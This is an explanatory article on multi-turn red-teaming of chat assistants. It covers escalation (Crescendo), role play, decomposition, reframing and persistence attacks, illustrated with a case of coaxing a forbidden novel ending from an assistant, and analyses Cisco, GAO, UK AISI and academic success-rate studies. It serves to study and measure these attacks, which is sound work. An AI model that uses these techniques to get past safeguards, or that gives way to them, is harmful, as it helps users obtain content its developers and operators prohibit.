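# The Order of Turns and Intermediate Requests in Multi-Turn Red-Teaming of Chat Assistants

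## What is a multi-turn red-team test?

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out where it fails. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The practice began in military war games and reached AI through cybersecurity. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point. Testers traditionally wanted to learn what kinds of failure were possible. They now increasingly report how often an attack works and use that number to rank systems, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

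A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation piece by piece. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, in full or in part. For example, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that aims to make ChatGPT decline the unsafe parts of a request and answer the rest with caution.

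A single-turn test sends one message and scores the reply. A multi-turn test uses a conversation, because an assistant that refuses a request in the first message may grant the same request in the fifth. In *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain that many safeguards work best when a single message states the harmful aim openly, and less well when the aim emerges gradually over a long exchange.

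A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The target request is the request whose answer the test scores, usually the last one in the conversation. An intermediate request comes earlier and either prepares for the target request or forms part of it. The direct ask is the target request made alone in a new conversation, and it is the baseline for everything else.

### What the model reads at each turn

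A chat model retains nothing between messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, which documents how programs send requests to Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so a developer who wants a fifth reply must resend the first four messages and replies along with the fifth message. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests in the same terms. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still needs the earlier text as input. Even when a developer links a new request to a stored reply, OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) as input. OpenAI's documentation illustrates why the earlier text matters with a user who asks for a joke and then asks the model to explain why it is funny. If the second request were sent alone, the model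 would have no joke to explain.

An earlier turn therefore influences a later reply through what it leaves in the transcript, which is mostly visible text, though some models also carry forward hidden reasoning. Testers can edit the earlier turns, which allows experiments that nobody could run on a person. Anthropic states that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's. However, Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation return an error if the developer supplies the beginning of the reply the model is about to write, so those models write the entire scored answer themselves.

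Memory features in consumer products complicate the baseline. With memory on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes similar functions for Claude. Someone who gets a refusal and tries again in a new chat on the same account has therefore not necessarily made a direct ask. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an unpersonalised mode that leaves out memory and custom instructions, but the company may still use limited safety-relevant context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps this context in notes called safety summaries, and in May 2026 their use extended to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The programming interface is better for a clean baseline because by default the request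 contains the whole conversation.

### The test loop

In a multi-turn test, a tester writes the user messages, the assistant replies, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether a reply counts as a failure of the safeguards. *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), describes the same loop but calls the tester the attacker and the assistant the victim.

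Suppose a publisher runs an assistant for readers of a detective novel. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the top of the transcript, allows it to discuss the book but forbids it to reveal the ending, which is that the island's doctor sank the ferry. In four successive messages, a tester asks where the story takes place, who the main characters are, what the doctor does on the night of the sinking, and which clues the detective has by the second-to-last chapter. The assistant answers all four. The fifth message, which asks who sank the ferry, is the target request, and the four before it are intermediate requests.

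Write H(t−1) for the history before turn t, q(t) for the user's message and r(t) for the reply. The starting history H(0) contains the system prompt, or nothing if there is none. Each turn then runs as follows:

1. The tester sends q(t). In a scripted test the tester has fixed every message before the conversation starts; in an adaptive test each message depends on the replies so far.
2. The assistant's model M produces a reply given both the message and the history: r(t) ∼ M( · | q(t), H(t−1)). The sign ∼ means that the model draws the reply from a range of possible ones, so the same transcript can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.
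3. The new pair joins the record: H(t) = H(t−1) + (q(t), r(t)).
4. The judge gives a score s(t) by comparing the reply with the prohibited content x. Some tests call the judge only once, after the last turn.

The attempt succeeds for the attacker if the score reaches a set threshold before the budget of turns and retries runs out.

Zhang and colleagues allow the judge to read either the latest reply alone or the whole history, and the choice can decide the outcome. If the tester asks separately who had a key to the engine room, who could swim and who gained from the insurance, the three answers together may reveal the ending even if no single reply does. Refusal is also a poor guide to whether the assistant leaked the ending. "I can't tell you who did it, but look again at the doctor's alibi" is a refusal that leaks, and an assistant can avoid leaking without refusing by confidently inventing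 a false ending. More generally, Chouldechova and colleagues note that a judge is often a highly imperfect stand-in for the criterion testers care about, and that researchers increasingly question equating safety with refusal.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the judge says that the assistant produced the prohibited content. If 8 of 20 conversations about the novel end with the culprit's name, the rate is 40%. Zhang and colleagues instead report the percentage of 159 harmful behaviours for which the model produced a successful reply. The two measures can differ when a tester makes more than one attempt per goal. With ten goals, five attempts at each and one success per goal, the rate is 20% of attempts but 100% of goals. Either rate must be compared with the rate for direct asks to show how much the conversation contributed. If the assistant had named the culprit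 in 7 of 20 direct asks, the four preparatory turns would have raised the rate only from 35% to 40%.

The conversation about the novel is an escalation, in which the requests move step by step from harmless ones towards the target request. The questions about the key, the swimming and the insurance are a decomposition, which splits one objective into parts that each look harmless. Persistence means repeating or rewording the same request after a refusal, with no preparation. In a retreat, the tester follows a failed request with a smaller one, such as asking whether the culprit is one of the islanders. Psychologists have found two similar patterns in people. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one, and in the door-in-the-face effect, people who refuse a large request become more likely to grant a smaller one.

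### Four things an earlier turn can change

Suppose the direct ask succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts and the five-turn conversation in 8 of 20. The gap of 35 percentage points shows that the earlier turns had an effect, but not which aspect of them caused it. The mere presence of earlier turns, the content of the user's messages, their order, and the assistant's four helpful replies about the plot could each have contributed, so each needs a separate comparison.

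| What may matter | Comparison | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| That earlier turns occurred | The direct ask, against the same request after four turns about gift wrapping and delivery | The wording of the target request |
| What a user message said | The question about the doctor, against an equally long one about delivery, with every earlier reply in both versions set to "Noted" | The number, length and place of the messages, and the replies |
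| Where a turn stood | The turn about the doctor in third place, against the same turn, reply included, in first place | The text of all the turns |
| What the assistant replied | The original replies, against "Noted" after each of the same four user messages | The user messages and their ordering |

For the first row, the target request has to make sense without a history. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) describes a hypothetical shopper who asks for a light travel laptop, adds a budget of $900 and good Linux support, and then writes "Not that one." Nobody could answer that last message in a new conversation. A direct ask about the novel that consisted only of "So it was him?" would fail in the same way, and the tester would mistake the assistant's failure to understand the question for a robust safeguard.

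The effect of a user message's content is harder to isolate, because a different question normally brings a different reply, so the second row fixes the replies. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of harmless long dialogues, separates the user's side from the assistant's by using three versions of the history. In the first, each model generates the history itself. In the second, every model receives the same user and assistant turns, which GPT-5.5 wrote beforehand. The third keeps those user turns but removes the substance of the assistant's replies. Removing it often lowered scores in one of the three dialogue types tested, which fits the idea that replies help a model keep track. But a model's own summaries could also preserve an outdated date or room assignment that later competed with the correct one. Replies without substance therefore change the conversation too, and a tester who answers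 "Noted" throughout measures the effect of the user's words only in that unusual setting.

A tester can isolate the effect of position by moving whole turns and changing nothing else. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) comes close to this, using harmless conversations in which personas disclose things at varying depth. The study reordered the disclosures but kept their average depth, their greatest depth and the position of the deepest one the same. Comparisons with the original order showed a significant difference in 5 of 416 cases for conversations that grew more personal and in 1 of 416 for those that grew less personal. The study also compared the effect of individual reorderings with the ordinary variation between separately generated conversations that followed the same plan, a check that any claim about order needs. Because the deepest disclosure never moved, the results cannot show what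 moving it would do, and the conversations did not test a safeguard. Reordering can also make a turn confusing. If a question about "the doctor's alibi" comes before anyone has mentioned a doctor, a change in the answer may reflect that confusion.

The assistant's own replies have been tested most thoroughly, again on harmless tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, tasks whose details arrived over several messages. They then replayed the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies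 held usable drafts.

Two controls make this result more convincing. Shorter replies also shorten the transcript, which could itself explain the gain. The researchers therefore took a subset of 264 conversations and repeated the placeholder until it matched the length of each original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short placeholder. A second attempt may also turn out better than a poor first one, so they reran 40 selected conversations on one model, Qwen3-14B, with the history unchanged. The edited versions still scored about 0.36 higher than these reruns. None of this involved refusals, so the effect sizes do not carry over to red-teaming, but the same method can be used there. In the novel example, it would show whether the assistant names the doctor partly because it has already written at length about the doctor's movements.

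Deleting the third turn to see whether the attack still works changes all four properties at once, because it removes a message and a reply, shortens the conversation and brings the remaining turns closer together. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) replaces the missing turn with a placeholder sentence and treats the resulting score as approximate. Turns interact strongly, and a transcript with a visible gap may be unlike anything the model normally receives. Because of these interactions, the four effects also need not add up to the 35 points. For example, the question about the doctor might matter only if the assistant answered it, and its position might matter only if the list of characters came first.

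Results also vary by chance from run to run. Li and colleagues ran 60 edits, chosen for their large effects, three times each with their models at the least random setting available. Only 43 had an effect in the same direction all three times. A single pair of conversations, one with the turn and one without, is therefore weak evidence about any of the four properties.

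## Which kinds of conversation lead assistants to harmful outputs?

Test designers group multi-turn conversations into families by how the user's other messages relate to the target request. The example of the assistant that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel can illustrate each family.

The best-known escalation attack is Crescendo, described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, first posted in April 2024). It starts with a general question and escalates gradually, with messages that refer back to the model's own replies. Russinovich and colleagues tried it on systems including ChatGPT, Gemini Pro and two Llama models. On a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, an automated version outperformed other attacks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and by 49–71% on Gemini Pro. Both models are now outdated. The comparison was with other attacks,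 so we can't tell from it how much the gradual ordering contributed.

In another family of conversations, the user sets up a role or a context before making the target request. A reader might ask the assistant to play the detective and then to give, in character, the speech that closes the case. The requests don't have to grow bolder, because the set-up changes what the target request appears to be. Some test suites treat ambiguous context as a separate family, in which the reader might mention "that ferry story" without naming the book, so that the assistant can't easily tell that its rule applies. Role play is older than multi-turn testing. Users were sharing single prompts that gave ChatGPT a persona soon after its release in 2022. By February 2025, *SafeDialBench*, a benchmark of multi-turn dialogues, listed role play among seven kinds of attack.

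Decomposition, as in the separate questions about the key, the swimming and the insurance, first appeared in papers at about the same time as Crescendo. *Speak Out of Turn* (February 2024) found that the answers were less harmful when the same parts were sent together in one message. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn research, reports that safeguards mostly hold at each separate step and fail at the last one, where the answers are combined.

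Reframing and persistence both start from a refusal. Reframing means asking for the same thing under a different description, for example as the answer key to a book-club quiz. PAIR, an automated method from 2023, resembles persistence because it rewords a request after each failure. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, the target model receives every PAIR prompt without any earlier conversation, so each retry is a separate single-turn conversation.

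The families overlap. A tester can escalate inside a role play and reframe whenever the assistant refuses, and an adaptive test may shift from one family to another. Suites also define their categories differently. *SafeDialBench* has categories for changes of topic and for fallacious arguments, which Cisco's tests lack. Cisco has a category for reframing after a refusal but none for plain persistence. Success rates for "role play" in different suites therefore aren't directly comparable.

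### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

In May 2026, Cisco, which makes network equipment and also sells AI security products, compared five families on the same set of models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn part consisted of 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

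Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table lists nine of the models in order of multi-turn success rate.

| Model | Single prompts (%) | Multi-turn attacks (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
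| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |

The other six, four Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%. The median across all models was therefore 16.20%, far below the 88% reported in headlines. The headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) puts an 88% success rate next to bioweapon queries, but the 88.30% in the May report is the rate for one configuration of Grok across all the topics tested.

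The ranking changes a great deal between the two columns, so the first column alone is a poor guide to the second. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, although about a third of the single prompts worked on it. GPT-5.4 looked almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but its multi-turn rate was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Does the family matter more than the model?

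The five attack families had similar average success rates across the 15 models, ranging from 20.04% for escalation to 29.89% for role play, with ambiguous context, reframing and decomposition in between. But within each family, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points.

Conley and Chang conclude that the families mainly separate models from one another. This is only partly convincing, because the models are about as far apart when the results aren't divided by family, with overall multi-turn rates spanning 80.41 points. A range also depends only on its two extremes. Thirteen of the 15 models lie between 7.89% and 43.47%, and Grok without reasoning scored high in every family, so much of the 80-to-89-point spread may reflect one very vulnerable configuration.

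A model that resists one family and gives way to another would be better evidence that families matter. *MUSE*, which used the same 200 goals for every strategy, provides an example in Claude Sonnet 4.6. With at most ten turns per attempt, Crescendo, which escalates gradually, succeeded for 13% of the goals by the stricter of two criteria. PAIR, which rewords the request without any history, succeeded for 46% by the same criterion. A third strategy, Violent Durian, never succeeded. An average over many models would hide such a difference if other models had the opposite weakness.

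The success criterion also affects the comparison. Under the looser criterion, Crescendo's success rate rose from 13% to 49% and PAIR's from 46% to 69%, so the gap between them shrank from 33 points to 20. The turn limit can also favour one family of attacks over another. Across all six models in *MUSE*, Violent Durian achieved 39% of its eventual successes within the first three turns, compared with 30% if they had been spread evenly over ten turns. Crescendo's successes accumulated more steadily up to the tenth turn, so a test that stopped after three turns would make escalation look weaker than a longer test would.

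Cisco's results varied more by topic than by family. Among topics with at least 50 attacks, the rate ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. That is a difference of almost 58 points, compared with 10 between the family averages. The samples are too thin to conclude that a conversation's subject matters more than its structure. Most topics have about five attacks per model, and a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, so a model's score on a topic may come from roughly one conversation. Topic could also distort the comparison between families if some families more often pursued the easier topics.

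### The effect of reasoning on Grok

Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with this feature on and off, using the same prompt bank. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%, and that of single-prompt attacks from 34.15% to 23.98%.

This comparison is the closest the study comes to a controlled experiment, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. A developer who turns reasoning off to save time or money may unknowingly give up a good deal of protection. But Grok with reasoning on still had the third-highest rate of the 15, and a result from one model can't establish that reasoning protects models in general.

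The result also leaves open how the protection works. The model might detect where the conversation is heading when the target request arrives. It might also answer the earlier turns more cautiously, leaving the attacker less to build on. Because the attacker adapts to each reply, the conversations with the two configurations soon diverge. Giving both configurations the same transcript up to the target request and comparing only their final replies would separate these explanations.

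### What the gap between single prompts and conversations means

GPT-5.4's rate was nine times as high in conversations as on single prompts. The study can't show that adding turns caused the difference, because the single prompts were a different test, not the target requests from the conversations asked on their own.

Many of the single prompts weren't direct requests. Cisco's set includes manipulations that fit into one message, such as impersonation and paraphrase, and its most successful type of single prompt worked 37.50% of the time. This may help explain the Nova results, because one-message manipulations may have worked better on those models than Cisco's multi-turn strategies did. Nova Lite's 64% rate on single prompts therefore doesn't mean that it grants 64% of plainly harmful requests, and the fall to 28.87% doesn't mean that a longer conversation made it safer. The two sets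 may also have different mixes of topics, which the topic results suggest could change a rate by many points.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in single-turn and multi-turn form. Overall, 21.0% of the single-turn versions and 24.1% of the multi-turn versions succeeded, but the results varied widely between models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only in multi-turn form and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single prompt, but attacks that worked as a single prompt often failed over several turns. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that which form works better can depend on the model, even when the content is held much more constant than it was in Cisco's comparison.

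Conley and Chang fairly describe their design as "comparative rather than causal". Cisco's blog post about the study goes further and calls multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". The post draws on *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, reaching 92.78% for Mistral Large-2. The blog post presents the closed models as continuing this pattern. Every closed model did fail some of the multi-turn attacks, but none of the three Nova models showed the increase from single-turn to multi-turn rates.

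The same post reports that wider gaps were more common among companies whose public statements emphasise capability than among those that emphasise safety. This is weak evidence for a claim about company philosophy, because the closed-model study covered only five companies and the gaps mix the effect of turns with the effect of different prompts.

Cisco recommends a manual review whenever a model's two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would flag eight of these 15 models. The rule is a sensible reason to look more closely, but it would miss a model with a 60% success rate in both tests, so it can't replace a limit on the rates themselves.

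### How precise are the rates?

Conley and Chang give each rate an approximate 95% interval. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of attacks, the usual formula puts the margin on each side at

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, like separate coin tosses, but attacks within one conversation share a history and probably a goal. A model that has complied once may be more likely to comply again, or less likely. If outcomes within a conversation tend to agree, five attacks in one conversation provide less information than five in separate conversations.

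Statisticians correct for similar outcomes within a conversation by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If Cisco divided its attacks evenly, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations, so m is about 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 73.35% would then have a margin of about 4.0 points if the attacks were independent, about 6.8 points if ρ were 0.5, and about 8.8 points if ρ were 1. The value of ρ for these conversations is unknown, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

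The correction doesn't change the contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but it matters for close comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 5.0 points higher than Opus 4.5's. Assuming independence, the margin for that difference is about 4.4 points, so the newer model would appear to be less resistant. With ρ = 0.5, the margin grows to about 7.5 points, which is too wide to tell the two models apart. Conley and Chang caution against reading much into small differences in rank. They also warn that their intervals may be too narrow, though the reason they give is that the formula works poorly for small samples.

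It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Conley and Chang describe an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, but they also write that the outcomes come from success flags on "attacker-response records", which might mean that each message and its reply counts separately. If so, a conversation with four harmless preparatory turns and a successful fifth would count as one success in five. The share of conversations in which the safeguards fail could then be much higher than the published rates. The comparison with single prompts would also be even less direct, because preparatory messages would lower the multi-turn rate.

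The rates also don't estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, because Cisco's team chose prompts partly for their high success rates and deliberately included difficult ones in sensitive areas. The analysis reused success labels from an earlier evaluation without judging the replies again. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, provided the judge made similar mistakes on all the models.

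### Deployed products and newer models

Cisco tested the models without the system prompts, content filters and other controls that a company may add in a product. These controls could block many of the attacks that succeeded. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. The study did not measure how much they reduce it, and Cisco has a commercial interest in the answer. In its blog post, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model and names its own product, Cisco AI Defense, as one that findings like these can inform. This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to look for results from organisations that don't sell AI security products.

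In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four finished products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that each product was randomly assigned one of two scenarios, one involving mass casualties and the other an attack on the electricity grid. Safeguards on all four products refused requests, removed content or suspended accounts, but GAO's testers got round them with common techniques, and each product generated a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked with experts and by other means that the plans were feasible. The information in them wasn't new, but the products assembled it in hours, when it might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

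GAO's investigation supports Chang's view that product safeguards can fail against a determined user, but it doesn't measure how often they fail. GAO tested each product on one scenario, and a tester who may keep trying for hours can eventually succeed even if nearly every attempt fails. The four successes also can't show whether escalation, role play or another family of attacks caused them, so the investigation doesn't test Cisco's comparison of families.

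The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effort needed to break through a model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute's testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models, though the testers still defeated the safeguards of every system. Recording only whether a model ever failed would not have shown this improvement, and some of these models would have appeared secure in a test limited to one hour.

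The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests that began in November 2023. The British government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also notes that protection varies between companies, which agrees with Cisco's finding of large differences between models. The difference between biological misuse and other topics is consistent with the wide spread by topic in Cisco's results, though Cisco's samples are too small to establish that spread on their own.

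There is less evidence on the models of late 2026. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Rochester and Microsoft, reports that an automated tester trained against each of four strongly safeguarded models, including GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 59.6% of first attempts on average. The other three models were older, so the average isn't GPT-6 Astra's own rate. Because it had practised on each model beforehand, the tester was also much better prepared than the one behind Cisco's figures, so the 59.6% can't show whether models have become more or less resistant since May.

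## Does the order of the turns matter?

Escalation could work for two different reasons. According to the accumulation hypothesis, more context weakens refusal however the user arranges it, so five turns in any order should help an attacker as much as five that escalate towards the target request. According to the organisation hypothesis, the arrangement itself has an effect, so two conversations of equal length can have very different success rates. Li and colleagues contrast these hypotheses in *SoK*, their August 2026 survey, because carefully organised attacks also tend to produce longer conversations, and earlier studies had not separated the effects of organisation and length.

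The answer affects testing and defence. If attacks worked only because turns accumulate, a test suite could use any long conversation, and a developer could limit the damage by ending conversations after a certain number of turns. If the organisation of the turns matters, the suite needs the right sequences, and a limit on length would miss short, well-ordered attacks.

The simplest form of accumulation already looks doubtful. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models complied less with a request when they had just answered one harmless turn. The two hypotheses also leave out a third possibility, that the content of the earlier turns matters but their order doesn't. In the detective novel example, the question about the doctor might help the tester wherever it appears. An experiment can therefore refute accumulation without showing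 whether order matters.

### Escalation compared with persistence

In the first of two experiments, Li and colleagues put 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench to four models in three ways: directly, with persistence, and with escalation. Persistence meant up to ten retries. Escalation began with safe, related topics and lasted at most ten turns. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

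| Model | Direct ask | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

All four models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The differences between the columns are more interesting. Persistence raised the rate by 2 to 6 percentage points over the direct ask, and escalation raised it by a further 35 to 59 points.

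For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n requests, the approximate 95% margin of error for their difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For the direct ask and persistence on GPT-4o, this gives a margin of about 10 points, so the 6-point gain from persistence could easily be chance. The gap between persistence and escalation is far larger than the margin on every model, so having more messages and more chances can't explain why escalation worked.

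This is weaker evidence against accumulation than it seems. The persistence condition allowed about as many turns as the escalation condition, but its transcripts were full of refusals, which are usually short, while the escalation transcripts were full of answers. The transcripts therefore probably differed in length, and the earlier refusals may have made another refusal more likely. A better control would be ten harmless questions on an unrelated subject, all fully answered, followed by the target request.

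The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the escalation and persistence conditions used different messages. To test that effect, the tester would have to ask the same preparatory questions in a different order before making the same target request.

GPT-4o judged every reply in both experiments, using JailbreakBench's evaluation prompt and a scale from 1 to 5. An attempt counted as a success if any reply within the turn limit scored at least 4. GPT-4o was judging its own replies in one row of the table, though it's hard to see why that would favour escalation in particular. The rule that any reply can count is a bigger concern, because it gave the two multi-turn conditions up to ten chances and the direct ask only one. The small gain from persistence suggests that extra chances alone helped little here.

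The same rule counts conversations in which the assistant complied at some point but not in its last reply. Feng and colleagues measured how often this happens with the escalation method that Li and colleagues used. Of the conversations that a judge counted as successful at some turn, between 26.5% and 37.5% ended with a reply that the same judge did not count as successful, depending on the judge and the set of requests. If GPT-4o behaved like the five models in that measurement, its 71% success rate under escalation would fall to between 44% and 52% when scored on the last reply alone, still far above the 18% for persistence. Counting any reply makes sense for testing whether the assistant ever produces harmful content, but a study of how earlier turns affect one particular request should score the answer to that request.

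### Rising, repeated and random questions

The second experiment comes closer to testing order. Li and colleagues combined 50 target requests from AdvBench with preparatory questions from a collection in which each question is labeled by how harmful it is. In the rising condition, each preparatory question was more harmful than the one before. In the repeated-low condition, all the preparatory questions were mild. The random condition used questions from across the available levels, in an order that did not rise steadily. All three conditions had the same number of turns.

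| Model | Rising | Repeated low | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ChatGLM | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The rising order was the strongest or tied for strongest on all seven models, so Li and colleagues' statement that it was the strongest on all seven is true only if ties count as wins. Repetition did as well as the rising order on both Vicuna models, and the random order did as well on Mistral. On Qwen2, the three conditions succeeded for 50, 48 and 47 of the 50 targets, a very small difference.

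With 50 targets, the margin of error for a difference between two middling rates is about 17 to 19 points. By that standard, the rising order clearly beat both alternatives on just one model, Llama-3, where it succeeded for 41 targets against 23 and 24. Li and colleagues also name ChatGLM as a model on which the advantage was especially pronounced, but its gaps of 8 and 14 points are both within the margin. (The formula treats the conditions as independent. A comparison target by target would be more precise, because all three used the same targets.)

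The comparison with the random condition is more relevant to order, since both conditions mixed mild and harmful questions. The gap was 72 points on each Vicuna model and 34 points on Llama-3, but at most 14 points on the other four models, so order probably made a large difference on three of the seven. The comparison with repetition shows clear gaps only on Llama-3 and Gemma. On Gemma, including more harmful questions seems to have helped, while putting them in rising order added little that the experiment could detect.

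Some of the ties are also less informative than they look. In a follow-up experiment that varied the pace of escalation on the same seven models, the success rate on Vicuna-7B was already at least 98% after the first round. A rising sequence and a repeated-low sequence both begin with a mild question, so most attacks on Vicuna-7B may have succeeded before the two conditions diverged. If so, the tie doesn't show that organisation is irrelevant to Vicuna-7B. Mistral has a similar problem, because two of the three conditions succeeded every time and neither had room to do better.

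The follow-up also gives some idea of how stable the results are. Its steadily rising order reached 0.68 on Llama-3 and 0.96 on ChatGLM, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 in the table. If the two set-ups were otherwise the same, as seems likely, repeating the rising condition changed the rate by 14 points on Llama-3 and 22 on ChatGLM. Chance in the final replies probably doesn't fully explain the 22-point change. The particular preparatory questions, which Li and colleagues sampled at random, may also have mattered. That variation affects every comparison in the table, and the margin of error above doesn't include it. The follow-up's main finding, that the best pacing differed by model, is another reason to doubt that one arrangement is generally superior.

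Neither alternative reordered a fixed set of turns. The repeated-low condition used milder questions, and the random condition preserved the mix of levels but not necessarily the questions. The models are also old and mostly small, and a permissive judge could have raised all the rates.

Li and colleagues are more careful in their formal conclusion than in their description of the table. They conclude that the results are consistent with organisation having an effect beyond that of the amount of context. The evidence supports this for Llama-3, and for the Vicuna models if the random condition is a fair comparison. It doesn't support a general advantage for rising order.

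### What happened when researchers shuffled the history

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to reordering a fixed set of turns. They shuffled the scenes in multi-scene role-play conversations while keeping the content and the final request the same, and compliance fell substantially.

Shortening the history also lowered compliance, as accumulation would predict. But keeping the last two scenes produced less compliance than keeping only the last one. Inserting a refusal into the history lowered compliance too, which supports the worry that persistence is an unfair control for escalation.

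Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the path rather than the content. It is reasonable to conclude that the path matters, but content seems to matter too, since removing it also reduced compliance. It is also unclear why shuffling reduced compliance. The reordered scenes may simply have confused the model, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about safeguards. Running the same shuffles with a harmless final request would test this, because confusion would also make those answers worse. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are also a generation or more behind those of late 2026.

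*Not All Turns Matter* provides observational evidence that the order of turns matters. It used a safety classifier to label each user message in five-turn attacks as safe, controversial or unsafe. Successful attacks tended to begin with safe messages and become more harmful later, while failed attacks either became harmful early or stayed harmless until the end.

Organisation predicts this pattern, but the pattern could have other causes. The attacker chose each message after seeing the previous replies, and could have asked for different things once the conversation was already failing. Part of the pattern also follows from the definition of success, because a user who never asks for anything harmful is unlikely to receive the prohibited content, whatever the order of the questions. Only random assignment of orders would rule out these explanations.

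Order seems to matter little in one setting. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) reordered the invented exchanges inside 30 very long prompts that had succeeded against two small models, and most of the prompts still worked. By contrast, *Order Matters* (2025) cites research on ordinary prompts in which reordering the worked examples had about as much effect as choosing different ones.

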